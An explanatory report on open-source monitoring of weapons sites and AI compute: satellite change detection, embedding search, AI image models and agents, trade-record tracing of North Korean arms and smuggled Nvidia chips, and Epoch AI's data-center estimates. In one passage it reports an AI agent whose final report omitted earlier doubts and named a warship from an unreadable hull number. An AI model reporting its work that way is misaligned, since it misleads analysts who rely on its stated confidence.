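Change detection compares images of one place over time, so it can flag a new site even if nobody has seen that type of site before. Software can do across a whole region what Kristensen did by hand at Jilantai. *Toward Nuclear Disarmament* (Göttsche and Glaser, 2021) describes programs that line up the images, correct their colors, screen out cloud, shadow and snow, and then alert an analyst to any remaining changes at a nuclear site.

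Most changes on the ground, such as crops ripening, rivers flooding and trees losing their leaves, are irrelevant to monitoring. An algorithm called COLD accounts for seasonal changes by learning each pixel's normal yearly cycle from past images and flagging departures from it. The system described in *GeoWATCH for Detecting Heavy Construction in Heterogeneous Time Series of Satellite Images* (2024) uses COLD's output as one of its inputs. Researchers developed the system for a challenge run by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies.

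GeoWATCH first searches a wide area for places and periods in which construction may have occurred. It then examines the images of each candidate and labels the phase of work, such as site preparation or active construction. If neither appears, it rejects the candidate. For example, a flooded field might pass the wide search but should fail this check because nobody builds there afterward.

Comparing satellite images over time suits silo fields and data centers, which take months or years to build. It misses sites completed before the first image, and it doesn't distinguish a missile base from a warehouse. A list of all new construction would be very long in a country that builds as much as China does.

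*Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model* (Ramirez, Overman and colleagues, 2026) describes an effort to build software that would also explain the construction. The researchers turned IARPA's labeled images into about 2.3 million questions and answers about pairs of images, to train a model that handles both pictures and language. They hope it will give answers such as "this completed building is likely a data center." The paper does not yet report test results, so it shows how such a system could be trained but not whether it would be reliable.

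### Searching for places that look alike

An analyst with a single image of a suspicious site can also search for similar places using a foundation model, a large neural network that has learned general patterns from huge numbers of unlabeled satellite images. The model converts each patch of ground into a list of numbers called an embedding, and patches that look alike tend to have similar lists.

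*Earth Embeddings* (2026) gives an example of the process. The user chooses a reference area and converts its image into an embedding, using the same model that produced a stored archive of embeddings. A program then compares the new embedding with those in the archive and returns the closest matches. It measures closeness by cosine similarity, which for two embeddings *a* and *b* is

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|).

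Here a · b means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. If each list is treated as an arrow in space, |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. A score of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means the patches have little in common.

The large model has to process each scene only once. *Enhancing Maritime Domain Awareness using Latent Space Representations* (2026) explains that much smaller programs can then search the stored embeddings without going back to the images. This makes searching a whole country affordable for a small group.

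The main limitation is low resolution. *Applying foundation model embeddings towards urban livability evaluation* (2026) compares several models, including AlphaEarth, which produces 64 numbers for every 10-meter pixel, and TerraMind, whose embeddings cover squares 160 meters wide. A typical dome over China's silos would fill about 41 AlphaEarth pixels but a sixth of a TerraMind square. A finished silo lid, six meters across, would fill less than a third of a single AlphaEarth pixel. An analyst with one image of a dome could reasonably try using AlphaEarth to look for others, but would be unlikely to find finished silos by their lids. The analyst would still need to check the results, because the closest matches to a rare site may include many ordinary buildings.

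Ready-made embeddings are less accurate than a model adjusted for a particular task, according to *Geospatial Machine Learning Libraries* (2025). Their file formats, resolutions and licenses also vary, which *Earth Embeddings as Products* (2026) identifies as a barrier to using them.

Choosing the best model is harder still because published scores for the same model sometimes disagree. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (Corley, Lehmann et al., 2026) reviewed 152 papers and found 252 cases in which at least two papers reported a result for what appeared to be the same test of the same model. Most results agreed closely, but in 47 cases they differed by five percentage points or more. In one test of mapping cashew plantations, the same model scored 30.1 in one paper and 62.2 in another. The review also found that 39% of the papers released no model that others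 could check. A high score for mapping crops is weak evidence that a model can find missile sites, especially if another team might not get the same score.

### Models that describe an image

Few published studies test AI on satellite images of weapons sites. In *MilChat*, Köksal and Alatan (2025) tested a small model that describes satellite images in words. They trained it on 101 images of air defense missile sites and 200 civilian images, with captions that gave visible features and then the conclusion they supported. They then rewarded it for using words such as "military" or "missile" when the image showed a missile site and for avoiding them otherwise.

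The model identified 164 of 203 military images in the test, a recall of 80.8%, and wrongly flagged two of 100 civilian images. Köksal and Alatan call this 98% precision, but the figure is the share of civilian images that the model correctly left alone. The difference matters in a wide search. With a 2% false alarm rate, the model would find about 16 of the 20 sites in the 100,000-tile example, but it would also wrongly flag about 2,000 other tiles. Because the test had only 100 civilian images, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%.

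The civilian images were also taken in and around cities, while many missile sites are remote. The model may have learned partly to distinguish urban areas from rural ones, which would be little help in searching a desert. The full collection of 318 military images covered only 129 sites, so the test contained repeated views of some sites.

General-purpose models from 2024 did much worse, with OpenAI's GPT-4o identifying 32% of the military images and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 identifying 33%. Those models are now long out of date, and the test was also strict, because Köksal and Alatan asked for a general description and counted an answer as correct only if it contained a military term. The wording of the question made a large difference to another model, Qwen2-VL-72B, which mentioned a military purpose in 101 of the 318 images when asked for a description but recognized 245 when asked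 whether the place was a military area. Köksal and Alatan don't report how many civilian images it would have called military if asked the same leading question.

The small model gives its reasons before its answer, which should help an analyst decide whether to believe an alert. If it mentions circular launch pads, the analyst can look for them. But the rewards in training depended on the military terms and the format of the answer, not on whether the reasons were true. Köksal and Alatan infer that the model relies heavily on shapes, because it sometimes mistakes round fields and industrial plants for missile sites. The earlier method, which detects launch pads and vehicles separately, is less fluent, but it marks each object it uses as evidence, so an analyst can check them.

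### Agents that read permits and local news

Even a perfect image may not reveal a building's purpose. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. That was probably an undercount, and companies have built many more since. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some using up to 500 megawatts. Mines and data centers can have similar buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, so a detector might identify all these features correctly and still mistake a mine for a data center.

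AI agents can help find documents that show where a facility is. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a search engine or mapping program, and chooses its next step based on the results. When researchers at Epoch AI can't find a data center in published satellite images, they use AI tools to look for written sources, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The search often turns up a document, such as a building permit, with a more precise address. The researchers can then check the site for cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation, and use Sentinel-2 images to see when land clearing began.

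Analysts can also use satellite images to check the documents. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that public lists of data centers vary in accuracy and completeness, and recommends satellite images as an independent source.

Agents may help most with foreign-language sources. Before language models, monitoring these sources required scarce specialists or poor machine translation, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, published by USI of India, a military think tank in New Delhi. An agent can read thousands of Chinese tenders and local news reports and pick out the few that mention a large substation or a military construction unit. It can also combine these findings with other leads, including those from algorithms that search customs data.

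Some records are unavailable. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that state and local rules determine which construction documents are public in the United States, so a building may exist even if an agent finds no permit for it. Governments can also withhold tenders for military sites altogether.

Agents can also put a real site in the wrong place. A team at Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research center, tested how well language models could extract locations from public text for nuclear inspections. *Optimizing Geospatial Assessments for Nuclear Safeguards Applications with Large Language Models* lists ambiguous place names, vague descriptions and misinformation among the difficulties. China's third silo field, for example, has gone by three names, so an agent could easily count it three times. The team checked the results against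 authoritative geographic data to try to make them more reliable.

*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) describes how researchers matched company records to maps and aerial images. Some addresses could belong to another building on the same campus, some images were out of date, and some new data centers might not appear in either source. The researchers examined the images themselves to decide whether each building could reasonably be a large data center.

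Small errors add up when an agent works through a long task alone. If each of three steps has a 90% chance of success, the chance of getting all three right is 73%. *OpenEarth-Agent* (2026) reports this effect in tests on satellite data. OpenAI's GPT-5 was right 76.66% of the time when tested separately on the final analysis, but 58.72% of the time when it also had to gather and process the data. Newer models should do better, but an analyst can still reduce errors by checking the work between steps. Small groups may be able to afford agents. *GeoNatureAgent Benchmark* (2026) compares nine models on 93 environmental mapping tasks, and anyone can download most of the models that had the best accuracy for their price.

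An AI agent's final report can leave out doubts recorded in earlier steps. *VICoT-Agent* (2025) gives an example in which an agent examines an image of an aircraft carrier in port. The initial description says the hull number is too blurred to read, and an object detector gives the ship scores below 0.4 out of 1 under the muddled label "military warship cargo ship". The agent then crops the image and converts it to black and white. Its final report gives the hull number as 72 and names the ship as the USS Abraham Lincoln, without mentioning the blur. An analyst can see from the saved steps that the name is based on two digits from a processed image, and can check whether they are visible in the original.

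## Tracing weapons and AI chips through trade, shipping and company records

Even a secret program usually buys something abroad, and goods that cross a border leave paperwork. This paperwork can show who supplied a weapons factory or data center, which satellite images rarely do. Analysts have used it for years to trace parts for North Korean weapons, and they now also use it to trace American AI chips that reach China despite the export controls the United States introduced in October 2022.

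### What each record contains

| Record | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Customs declaration | Type of goods, value, sender and recipient | The trader fills it in and may lie |
| Bill of lading (a carrier's receipt for cargo) | Sender, recipient, ship and described cargo | Carriers seldom open containers to check |
| Ship position signal | A ship's identity, position and course | The crew can switch it off or send false data |
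| Company register | Directors, shareholders and address | Hired stand-ins can hide the real owner |
| Procurement tender or contract | What a public body wants or has agreed to buy, and from whom | It does not prove delivery |
| Part recovered from a weapon | Maker, model and often date of manufacture | It does not identify the seller |

Some countries release records of individual shipments, which companies such as Panjiva collect and sell. Others publish only totals for each product code. The first six digits of these codes mean the same thing in nearly every country, but the categories are broad. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia puts complete computer systems under 8471.50 and its AI chips and graphics cards under 8473.30, a code for computer parts. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia began to rise right after the United States restricted chip sales to China, but nobody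 could tell AI servers from cheap laptops by the codes alone.

Ships broadcast their positions by radio to avoid collisions, and anyone with a receiver can pick up the signals. Each large ship also has a number that stays with the hull when an owner changes the ship's name or flag.

### From a customs entry to an arms ship

C4ADS (2016), a Washington nonprofit, worked with South Korea's Asan Institute to map North Korean trading networks in China. After a C4ADS investigation, the United States imposed sanctions on the Chinese company Dandong Hongxiang, and China also took action against it. Panjiva counted $286 million of goods that the company imported from North Korea between January 2013 and July 2016, and $175 million that it exported.

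A later C4ADS investigation connected an entry in Chinese customs data to a ship carrying weapons. Fortune's *North Korea's Complex Sanctions-Evading Network Could Be Defeated* (2017) describes the first steps. The company Dandong Dongyuan Industrial sent $28.5 million of goods to North Korea from 2013 to 2016, including a June 2016 shipment of $790,000 of "radio navigational aid apparatus." Experts at the James Martin Center said this category could include guidance devices for ballistic missiles. It also covers ordinary receivers for boats and cars, so the entry justified investigating the company but proved little.

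Hong Kong's company register listed Dandong Dongyuan's owner, Sun Sidong, as the owner of another firm, which had once owned the cargo ship Jie Shun. Egypt had seized the ship in August 2016 with 30,000 North Korean rocket-propelled grenades hidden under iron ore. A bill of lading for 1,998 tons of ore, listed in OpenSanctions' online database, named a North Korean sender and another company in Dandong as the recipient. Position signals were less useful because, as the UN's expert panel on North Korea reported in 2017, the crew had kept the transmitter off for most of the voyage.

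Sun's firm was a former owner of the ship, but Egyptian authorities determined that Hua Heng Shipping owned it at the time of the seizure. RUSI (2021), a defense institute in London, found that Hua Heng was registered to Li Anshan, the chief captain of a Chinese shipping company that had the same address, phone number and fax number as Sun's firm. The ship may therefore have stayed within one group of business partners, although the shared contact details don't show that Sun knew about the grenades.

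The US Treasury sanctioned Sun in 2017 for exporting goods to North Korea, including items associated with nuclear reactors. The Washington Post reported that Egypt searched the ship after a tip from the United States. Analysts did not find the weapons through open records, but the records later helped connect the seized ship to people and companies that could go on trading.

### Parts from a wrecked missile

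Investigators can also start with a weapon and work backward. They photograph the marks on each component and identify its manufacturer, then ask the manufacturer, and after that its distributors, to name the buyer. The weapon cannot have been finished before the latest date marked on its components.

Conflict Armament Research, a British group, examined the remains of a North Korean ballistic missile after an attack on the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv. Its *North Korean missile relies on recent electronic components* (2024) reports more than 290 foreign electronic components in the remains. Many had been made within the previous three years, so North Korea had obtained them recently, despite long-standing UN sanctions. ABC 17 News reports that 75% of the components came from companies incorporated in the United States, 16% from European companies and 9% from Asian ones.

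These are shares by brand, not shares of exports, because an American company may make a chip in Asia and sell it to a distributor there, who resells it. IISS (2025) traced the procurement routes of foreign parts in Russian, Iranian and North Korean missiles and drones, relying partly on Conflict Armament Research's fieldwork. Tracing parts this way works only after someone has used or captured the weapon, so it is little help in finding a program early.

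### When two countries' figures disagree

One country's exports should be another country's imports, so analysts compare the two sets of figures, known as mirror statistics. Suppose country A reports exporting 100 machines to country B in a year, but B reports importing only 60 from A. The missing 40 may have ordinary explanations:

- Ten were still at sea on December 31, so B will count them next year.
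- Twelve only changed ships in B on the way to a third country, but A's exporters had listed B as the destination.
- Five are in a customs warehouse in B and have not formally entered the country.
- Six arrived, but B's customs officers recorded them as machine parts.

That leaves seven machines unexplained. A trader may have secretly sent them on to a country under sanctions, or smuggled them into B to avoid import duty. They may also never have existed, if A's exporter inflated its sales to claim a tax refund. An analyst who announced that 40 machines had been diverted would have exaggerated the possible diversion almost sixfold.

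Import values usually include freight and insurance and export values usually don't, so the importing country's figure should be slightly higher. Even large, well-staffed statistical agencies publish figures that disagree. The New York Fed attributes part of the gap between American and Chinese figures to underreporting of US imports from China, and tariffs give importers a motive to underreport.

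Epoch AI applied the method to AI servers. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Freight and insurance can explain only a little of the $3.2 billion difference, but indirect routes could explain more. Import statistics usually credit goods to the country that made them, so a server assembled in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong could count as an import from Malaysia in China's figures but as an export to Hong Kong in Malaysia's.

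The direction of the gap fits smuggling. Someone shipping restricted chips out of Malaysia has good reason to hide them, but the Chinese buyer has much less reason to, because selling them is legal in China. Epoch AI says only that the data are "consistent with" about $3 billion of smuggling, which seems right.

Mirror statistics fail when both sides leave out the same goods or one side publishes nothing. North Korea does not publish regular trade figures. China's figures show that its trade with North Korea fell steeply as sanctions tightened, but growing smuggling may make the fall look larger than it was, according to the National Committee on North Korea's *China-DPRK Trade*.

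### Matching companies and flagging odd shipments

Investigators can represent a trading network as a graph, in which each company, person, ship, address or phone number is a point and each recorded connection is a line. The hard part is deciding when two records refer to the same thing. C4ADS (2019) found that two companies in Dandong had registered the same address with slightly different Chinese characters. A program that required an exact match would have missed the link, but one that accepts matches that are too loose will merge the records of different people with similar names.

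Some shared details are also better evidence of a real link than others. If three companies share an address, an investigator can check all three pairs. But an agent who sets up companies for clients may register 3,000 at one office, which makes about 4.5 million pairs, nearly all meaningless. Software that searches for links therefore needs to give less weight to common addresses and more to a private phone number or an unusual combination of directors.

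Software can match ordinary business records well. In *Deep Entity Matching with Pre-Trained Language Models* (2020), Li and colleagues matched a list of 789,000 company records with another of 412,000, scoring 96.5% on a measure that combines precision and recall. But most companies on such lists are not trying to hide their connections. Results will probably be worse for shell companies, which exist largely on paper and can use hired directors and a new name for each deal.

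Other software looks for shipments that don't fit their description. For example, a server with eight H100 chips weighs about 130 kilograms and may cost $300,000, or roughly $2,300 per kilogram. A two-kilogram laptop that costs $400 is $200 per kilogram. If the records include weight, a box of "computer parts" declared at $2,300 per kilogram is worth investigating. A smuggler can defeat this check by declaring a low price.

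Kim, Tsai and colleagues tested a more elaborate program on customs fraud in *DATE* (2020). About 2.2% of the shipments in their test were illegal. Of the 1% that the program rated most suspicious, 92.7% were illegal, so inspecting only those would have caught about 41% of all the illegal shipments. But the program had learned from years of past inspections, which private analysts don't have, and there are far fewer known cases of chip smuggling to learn from than of tax fraud.

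### Following AI chips into China

Chinese universities and state institutes publish tenders, some of which name the chips to be supplied. For a New York Times investigation, C4ADS searched more than 100,000 procurement documents and found buyers that the United States had blacklisted for supporting China's military. The Wire China found that at least 23 of Nvidia's named Chinese partners had won bids to supply blacklisted institutions, though the records did not show that every deal included Nvidia products.

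C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) covers contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. It counts at least 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million, often bought as part of large orders for many products. One state institute, for instance, bought four A100s for a "communications management platform". The A100 has been under export controls only since October 2022, so a seller could have imported some of these chips legally before then. One listed example was a tender that a university had not yet awarded.

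Trade data show some of the routes AI chips take to China. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an investigative group, found six shipments of A100 and H100 chips, worth $642,060 in total, bound for two Chinese companies through two other Asian countries. C4ADS (2026) found 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. C4ADS says its totals almost certainly understate the trade, so the data are better evidence of the routes than of the number of chips shipped.

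### Estimating the total

The main estimates of the total are below. They use H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance.

| Estimate | Period | Middle estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

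The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips of various types were smuggled into China in 2024. Part of its evidence was a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, where it found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers who gave their stock reported an average of about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for listings of separate cards. These figures implied about 100,000 H100s in stock, although CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

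Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two calculations. One, adapted from CNAS, multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. The middle of those ranges, about 75 sellers with 1,560 chips each, gives roughly 118,000 chips. Epoch AI then adds more chips to account for buyers who arrange their own smuggling.

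The other calculation starts with reported cases, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly nine-tenths of these come from two cases, one involving servers from the American company Super Micro and the other involving Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Press reports said Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia had found the equivalent of only 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, but this gap is much weaker evidence than an indictment, so Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

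Epoch AI discounts the reported cases for false claims and failed deliveries, then adjusts for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment affects the estimate most. If 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, the true total would be about 190,000 if investigators detect 80% of smuggling, 600,000 if they detect 25%, and 1.5 million if they detect 10%. Epoch AI's own range from the reported cases is similar, at 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips, so Epoch AI's middle estimate of about 25% draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

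Epoch AI's combined range is probably too narrow. It averages two calculations, which lets errors in one cancel errors in the other, but some of the same chips may appear in both, and both rely on the same kind of press reports. The upper end of the seller calculation alone is 2.3 million. The agreement among Epoch AI, CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk isn't strong confirmation either, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS method.

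Even so, the estimates suggest that large-scale smuggling almost certainly took place. Epoch AI's middle figure for smuggled chips would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity, and the top of its range would be most of that capacity. The estimates leave out chips in other countries that Chinese companies rent over the internet, which is generally legal. Analysts can look for further evidence in data centers' power use.

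### The cases that reached court

The first large case to produce guilty pleas involved the Houston company Hao Global. The company and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. They had used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors say that in a related scheme, workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company, "SANDKYAN", and the paperwork described the chips as generic computer parts. Epoch AI counts only 1,776 chips from the Hao Global case as having reached China, far fewer than $160 million would buy, so the dollar values announced in such cases can greatly overstate how many chips were delivered.

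The Super Micro case is much larger. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes charges against a co-founder, a manager in Taiwan and a broker. Prosecutors say a company in Southeast Asia bought $2.5 billion of servers, claiming to be the final user, and had many of them repacked in unmarked boxes for China. The indictment gives a value for only one set of diversions, which totaled at least $510 million between late April and mid-May 2025. That is about 38 times the value of the 50 shipments that C4ADS found over three years. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that the broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself.

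According to the indictment, the group also set up thousands of dummy servers to deceive Super Micro's auditors and reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection. Security cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. On-site inspectors can therefore be fooled too, and private analysts would have had neither the camera footage nor the group's encrypted messages.

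Other cases are at an earlier stage. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with seeking millions of dollars' worth of chips to send to China through Thailand (Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center, *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, 2026). In October police arrested Greg Lui, a Californian whom the Department of Justice accuses of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling*, 2026). CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (2026) dates the alleged shipments to 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's April 2026 list does not name Lui, which suggests that even large cases can take years to become public.

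### Losing access to the records

Governments can restrict access to records that embarrass them. Russia stopped publishing detailed customs statistics in 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The number of signals that shore receivers picked up from ships near China fell by about 90% in late 2021, as a new Chinese data law took effect. Satellites can still receive many signals, but they work less well in crowded waters. In 2023 foreign subscribers lost access to parts of some Chinese business databases. The Wall Street Journal reported that American think tanks' use of open Chinese sources had helped prompt those restrictions, so publishing findings can make later investigations harder.

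Investigators of North Korea also lost an official partner, the UN Security Council's panel of experts, which had monitored sanctions on the country since 2009. The panel could ask governments for information, and its reports went to a council that included China and Russia. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's renewal while China abstained, and its mandate ended on April 30.

In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the work outside the UN. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. The team can draw on its members' intelligence, but it has no UN mandate and doesn't include Russia or China.

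Private groups have also continued this monitoring. In November 2024 the Open Source Centre, a British nonprofit, used satellite images to count 43 visits by North Korean tankers to a Russian oil terminal since March. The tankers had switched off their position signals. The group used the ships' size and how low they sat in the water to estimate that they had carried away more than a million barrels of oil, at least twice the UN's annual limit for refined products. Russia, the supplier, is a permanent member of the UN Security Council, which is responsible for enforcing that limit.

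## Estimating the size of AI data centers from outside

Trade records rarely show where AI chips end up, but chips in use need electricity and give off heat. A data center's power and cooling equipment therefore limits how many chips it can run. Epoch AI uses this limit to estimate the size of large AI data centers, and it has published the results in an open database since November 2025. Its staff find a site, collect images and documents about it, and then calculate its power, number of chips and cost. Epoch AI counts several buildings as one data center if they contain specialized AI chips, have the same operator or hardware owner, and are within about 10 kilometers of each other.

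### Recognizing a data center

The search for a data center usually begins with a company announcement, a news report or a social media post. For example, Epoch AI staff read that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They scanned satellite images of the county, found a large patch of newly cleared land, and matched the buildings there to those at an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. Lewis and Eveleth had identified the Yumen silos by the same kind of comparison. Staff find some sites by accident, as when they were looking for part of a Meta data center in New Albany, Ohio, and came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites.

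From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse or factory, so the staff look for a combination of equipment around it:

- **Cooling units.** AI chips produce so much heat that the cooling equipment usually extends outside, as rows of boxes with fans on top. They stand on the roof or beside the building.
- **Backup generators.** These are usually diesel-powered and form a neat row of rectangular boxes along the building, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks.
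- **A substation.** In the United States this is usually an open gray slab covered with electrical equipment and cables. In China a plain building often encloses it, and only the cables coming out give it away.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, a large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse rather than a data center.

Counting the fans on each cooling unit takes images with a resolution of about 30 centimeters or better, which Epoch AI buys. In the United States, it can also use the air quality permits that companies normally need for diesel generators, which pollute the air. These permits show how many generators there are and how much power each can supply. The generators' combined capacity is often close to the data center's peak power, but some of the largest AI sites now have much less backup. Companies also reveal a good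 deal themselves. 404 Media quotes a database entry in which Epoch AI inferred, from turbines that looked connected and from Elon Musk's posts, that 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips were running at a site.

### From cooling fans to chips

The first quantity to estimate is IT power, the electricity that the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI calculates it as

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

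The capacity of a cooling unit depends on its type and on features visible from above, such as the number and diameter of its fans. Epoch AI derived this relationship from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. Multiplying IT power by another factor gives the power of the whole facility. By default, this factor is 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others.

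The next step converts power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead).

Server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips, and IT overhead covers the remaining computing equipment. For servers without Nvidia chips, Epoch AI uses a combined factor of 1.74. Finally,

H100-equivalents = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵),

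where the last figure is the H100's peak speed with 8-bit numbers, the format that Epoch AI believes developers use for most of the largest training runs.

Suppose a building has 100 megawatts (MW) of IT power, and its chips each draw 1,000 watts and perform like 2.5 H100s. With the combined factor of 1.74, it holds about 57,500 chips, or 144,000 H100-equivalents. If it instead holds H100s, which draw 700 watts each, it has about 82,000 of them. The choice of chip changes the estimate by 75%, even though the fans outside could look identical in both cases.

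Epoch AI usually infers which chip a data center uses from its estimates of which chips each company has bought, assuming that a chip goes into service about three months after its sale. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft data center that opened by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia's B200. If a company has announced the type and number of chips, Epoch AI can calculate the IT power directly from them, which it considers more reliable than counting fans.

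### Omaha, Fairwater and the size of the errors

Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, provided a check on the cooling model. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, from which the model estimates a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. The industry's usual conversion is 4,396 watts of heat removed for every three gallons per minute, which gives about 211.7 MW, within 1% of the model's estimate.

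That figure is cooling capacity, and the IT power could be much lower. Google's cooling overhead should be between 1 and 1.2, which would make the IT power 175 to 210 MW. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 MW for each building. Spare cooling towers might account for some of the difference. The permit is therefore good evidence that Epoch AI can estimate a cooling tower's capacity from its fans, but weak evidence that it can tell how much computing equipment the towers serve.

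Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so for an estimate of 100 MW, the true value would usually be between 71 and 140 MW. The error could in theory reach a factor of two, because a cooling unit's output depends on how its owner runs it, and images don't show fan speed. The model's estimates have been between 77% and 118% of the reference values Epoch AI could find. But Epoch AI adjusted the model partly to fit those values after finding larger errors, so errors at new sites will probably be larger.

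The worst published mistake came from misidentifying equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts (GW). The staff noticed the error because that figure was far too high for a building of that size, but if a similar mistake had doubled the figure for a smaller site, the result might have looked reasonable.

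Standard Amazon buildings are a more persistent problem because they have no obvious cooling fans outside. A single building can still hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI leaves these buildings out of its cooling model and expects the design to become less practical as chips use more power.

Using several sources for one site can narrow the range of estimates. Epoch AI compared six estimates of the total power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, based on the cooling equipment, the chips and direct reports of the site's capacity. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. It has fewer sources for most other sites.

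Forecasts add further errors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) predicted that Colossus 2, Musk's second data center in the Memphis area, would pass 1 GW of total power in February 2026. Epoch AI's June table shows the site with only half of its expected July capacity in early April, so the forecast was at least two months early. The forecast for Fairwater's first phase was closer, with an opening expected in March and the table showing it running by mid-April.

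Epoch AI also revises its past estimates. The June table lists Omaha at 65,000 H100-equivalents in November 2024, but by September 2026 Epoch AI had raised its estimate for that date to 88,000. Comparisons between countries or companies should use estimates from the same version of the database.

### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Epoch AI's most detailed study of a Chinese site covers a Huawei data center campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) relied mainly on commercial satellite images and the cooling model. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings, so it was hard to tell from the buildings alone which ones held AI chips.

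The cooling equipment differed much more. In the North zone, one building had three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and another had no cooling equipment that Cottier and Bye could identify. Roofs in the South zone had far more equipment. Modern AI servers tend to use over ten times as much power in a given space as the industry average, so Cottier and Bye excluded the North zone. That left four apparently complete buildings, two in the South zone and two in the West, with enough cooling for an estimated 286 MW of IT power.

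They then had to work out which of the four were running. In some images the fans had colored "ghosts" around them. A satellite camera typically records different colors a fraction of a second apart, so a turning fan blade is in a slightly different place in each color and leaves ghosts when software combines the colors. A stationary fan looks sharp. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* cites the same clue as evidence that a building in Virginia is operating.

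Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the order in which the buildings opened. Building 1's fans looked blurred in imagery by June 2025, and an image from March 2026 shows what appears to be condensed water vapor above its cooling towers. Building 4 had no vapor in March and a crane was still over it, but by May its fans were turning and cars were parked outside. Building 5 was running by August. Building 2 had shown no sign of operation, although a local government announcement indicated that it was finished in September. Epoch AI allowed three months for installing servers, so it expects Building 2 to open in December.

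Moving fans show that a building is in use, but not how full it is. Epoch AI therefore multiplies each building's capacity by about 76%, the reported share of server racks in use across the Horinger New Area, which is the development around the campus. This reduces the total from 286 MW to about 216 MW, of which 170 MW are in the three buildings already running. The adjustment is sensible but rough, since Huawei's buildings could be much fuller or emptier than the area as a whole.

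To identify the chips, Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed that chips enter use four months after they are sold. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Each 910C has roughly 0.76 times the performance of an H100, so the 910Cs amount to about 80,000 H100-equivalents. The 910Bs bring the total to about 81,000, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

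Cottier and Bye consider the estimate plausible partly because the campus would use only 11% of the 907,000 Ascend 910Cs that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. This check is weak because an estimate of twice as many chips would also have passed, and because the sales figure is another Epoch AI estimate.

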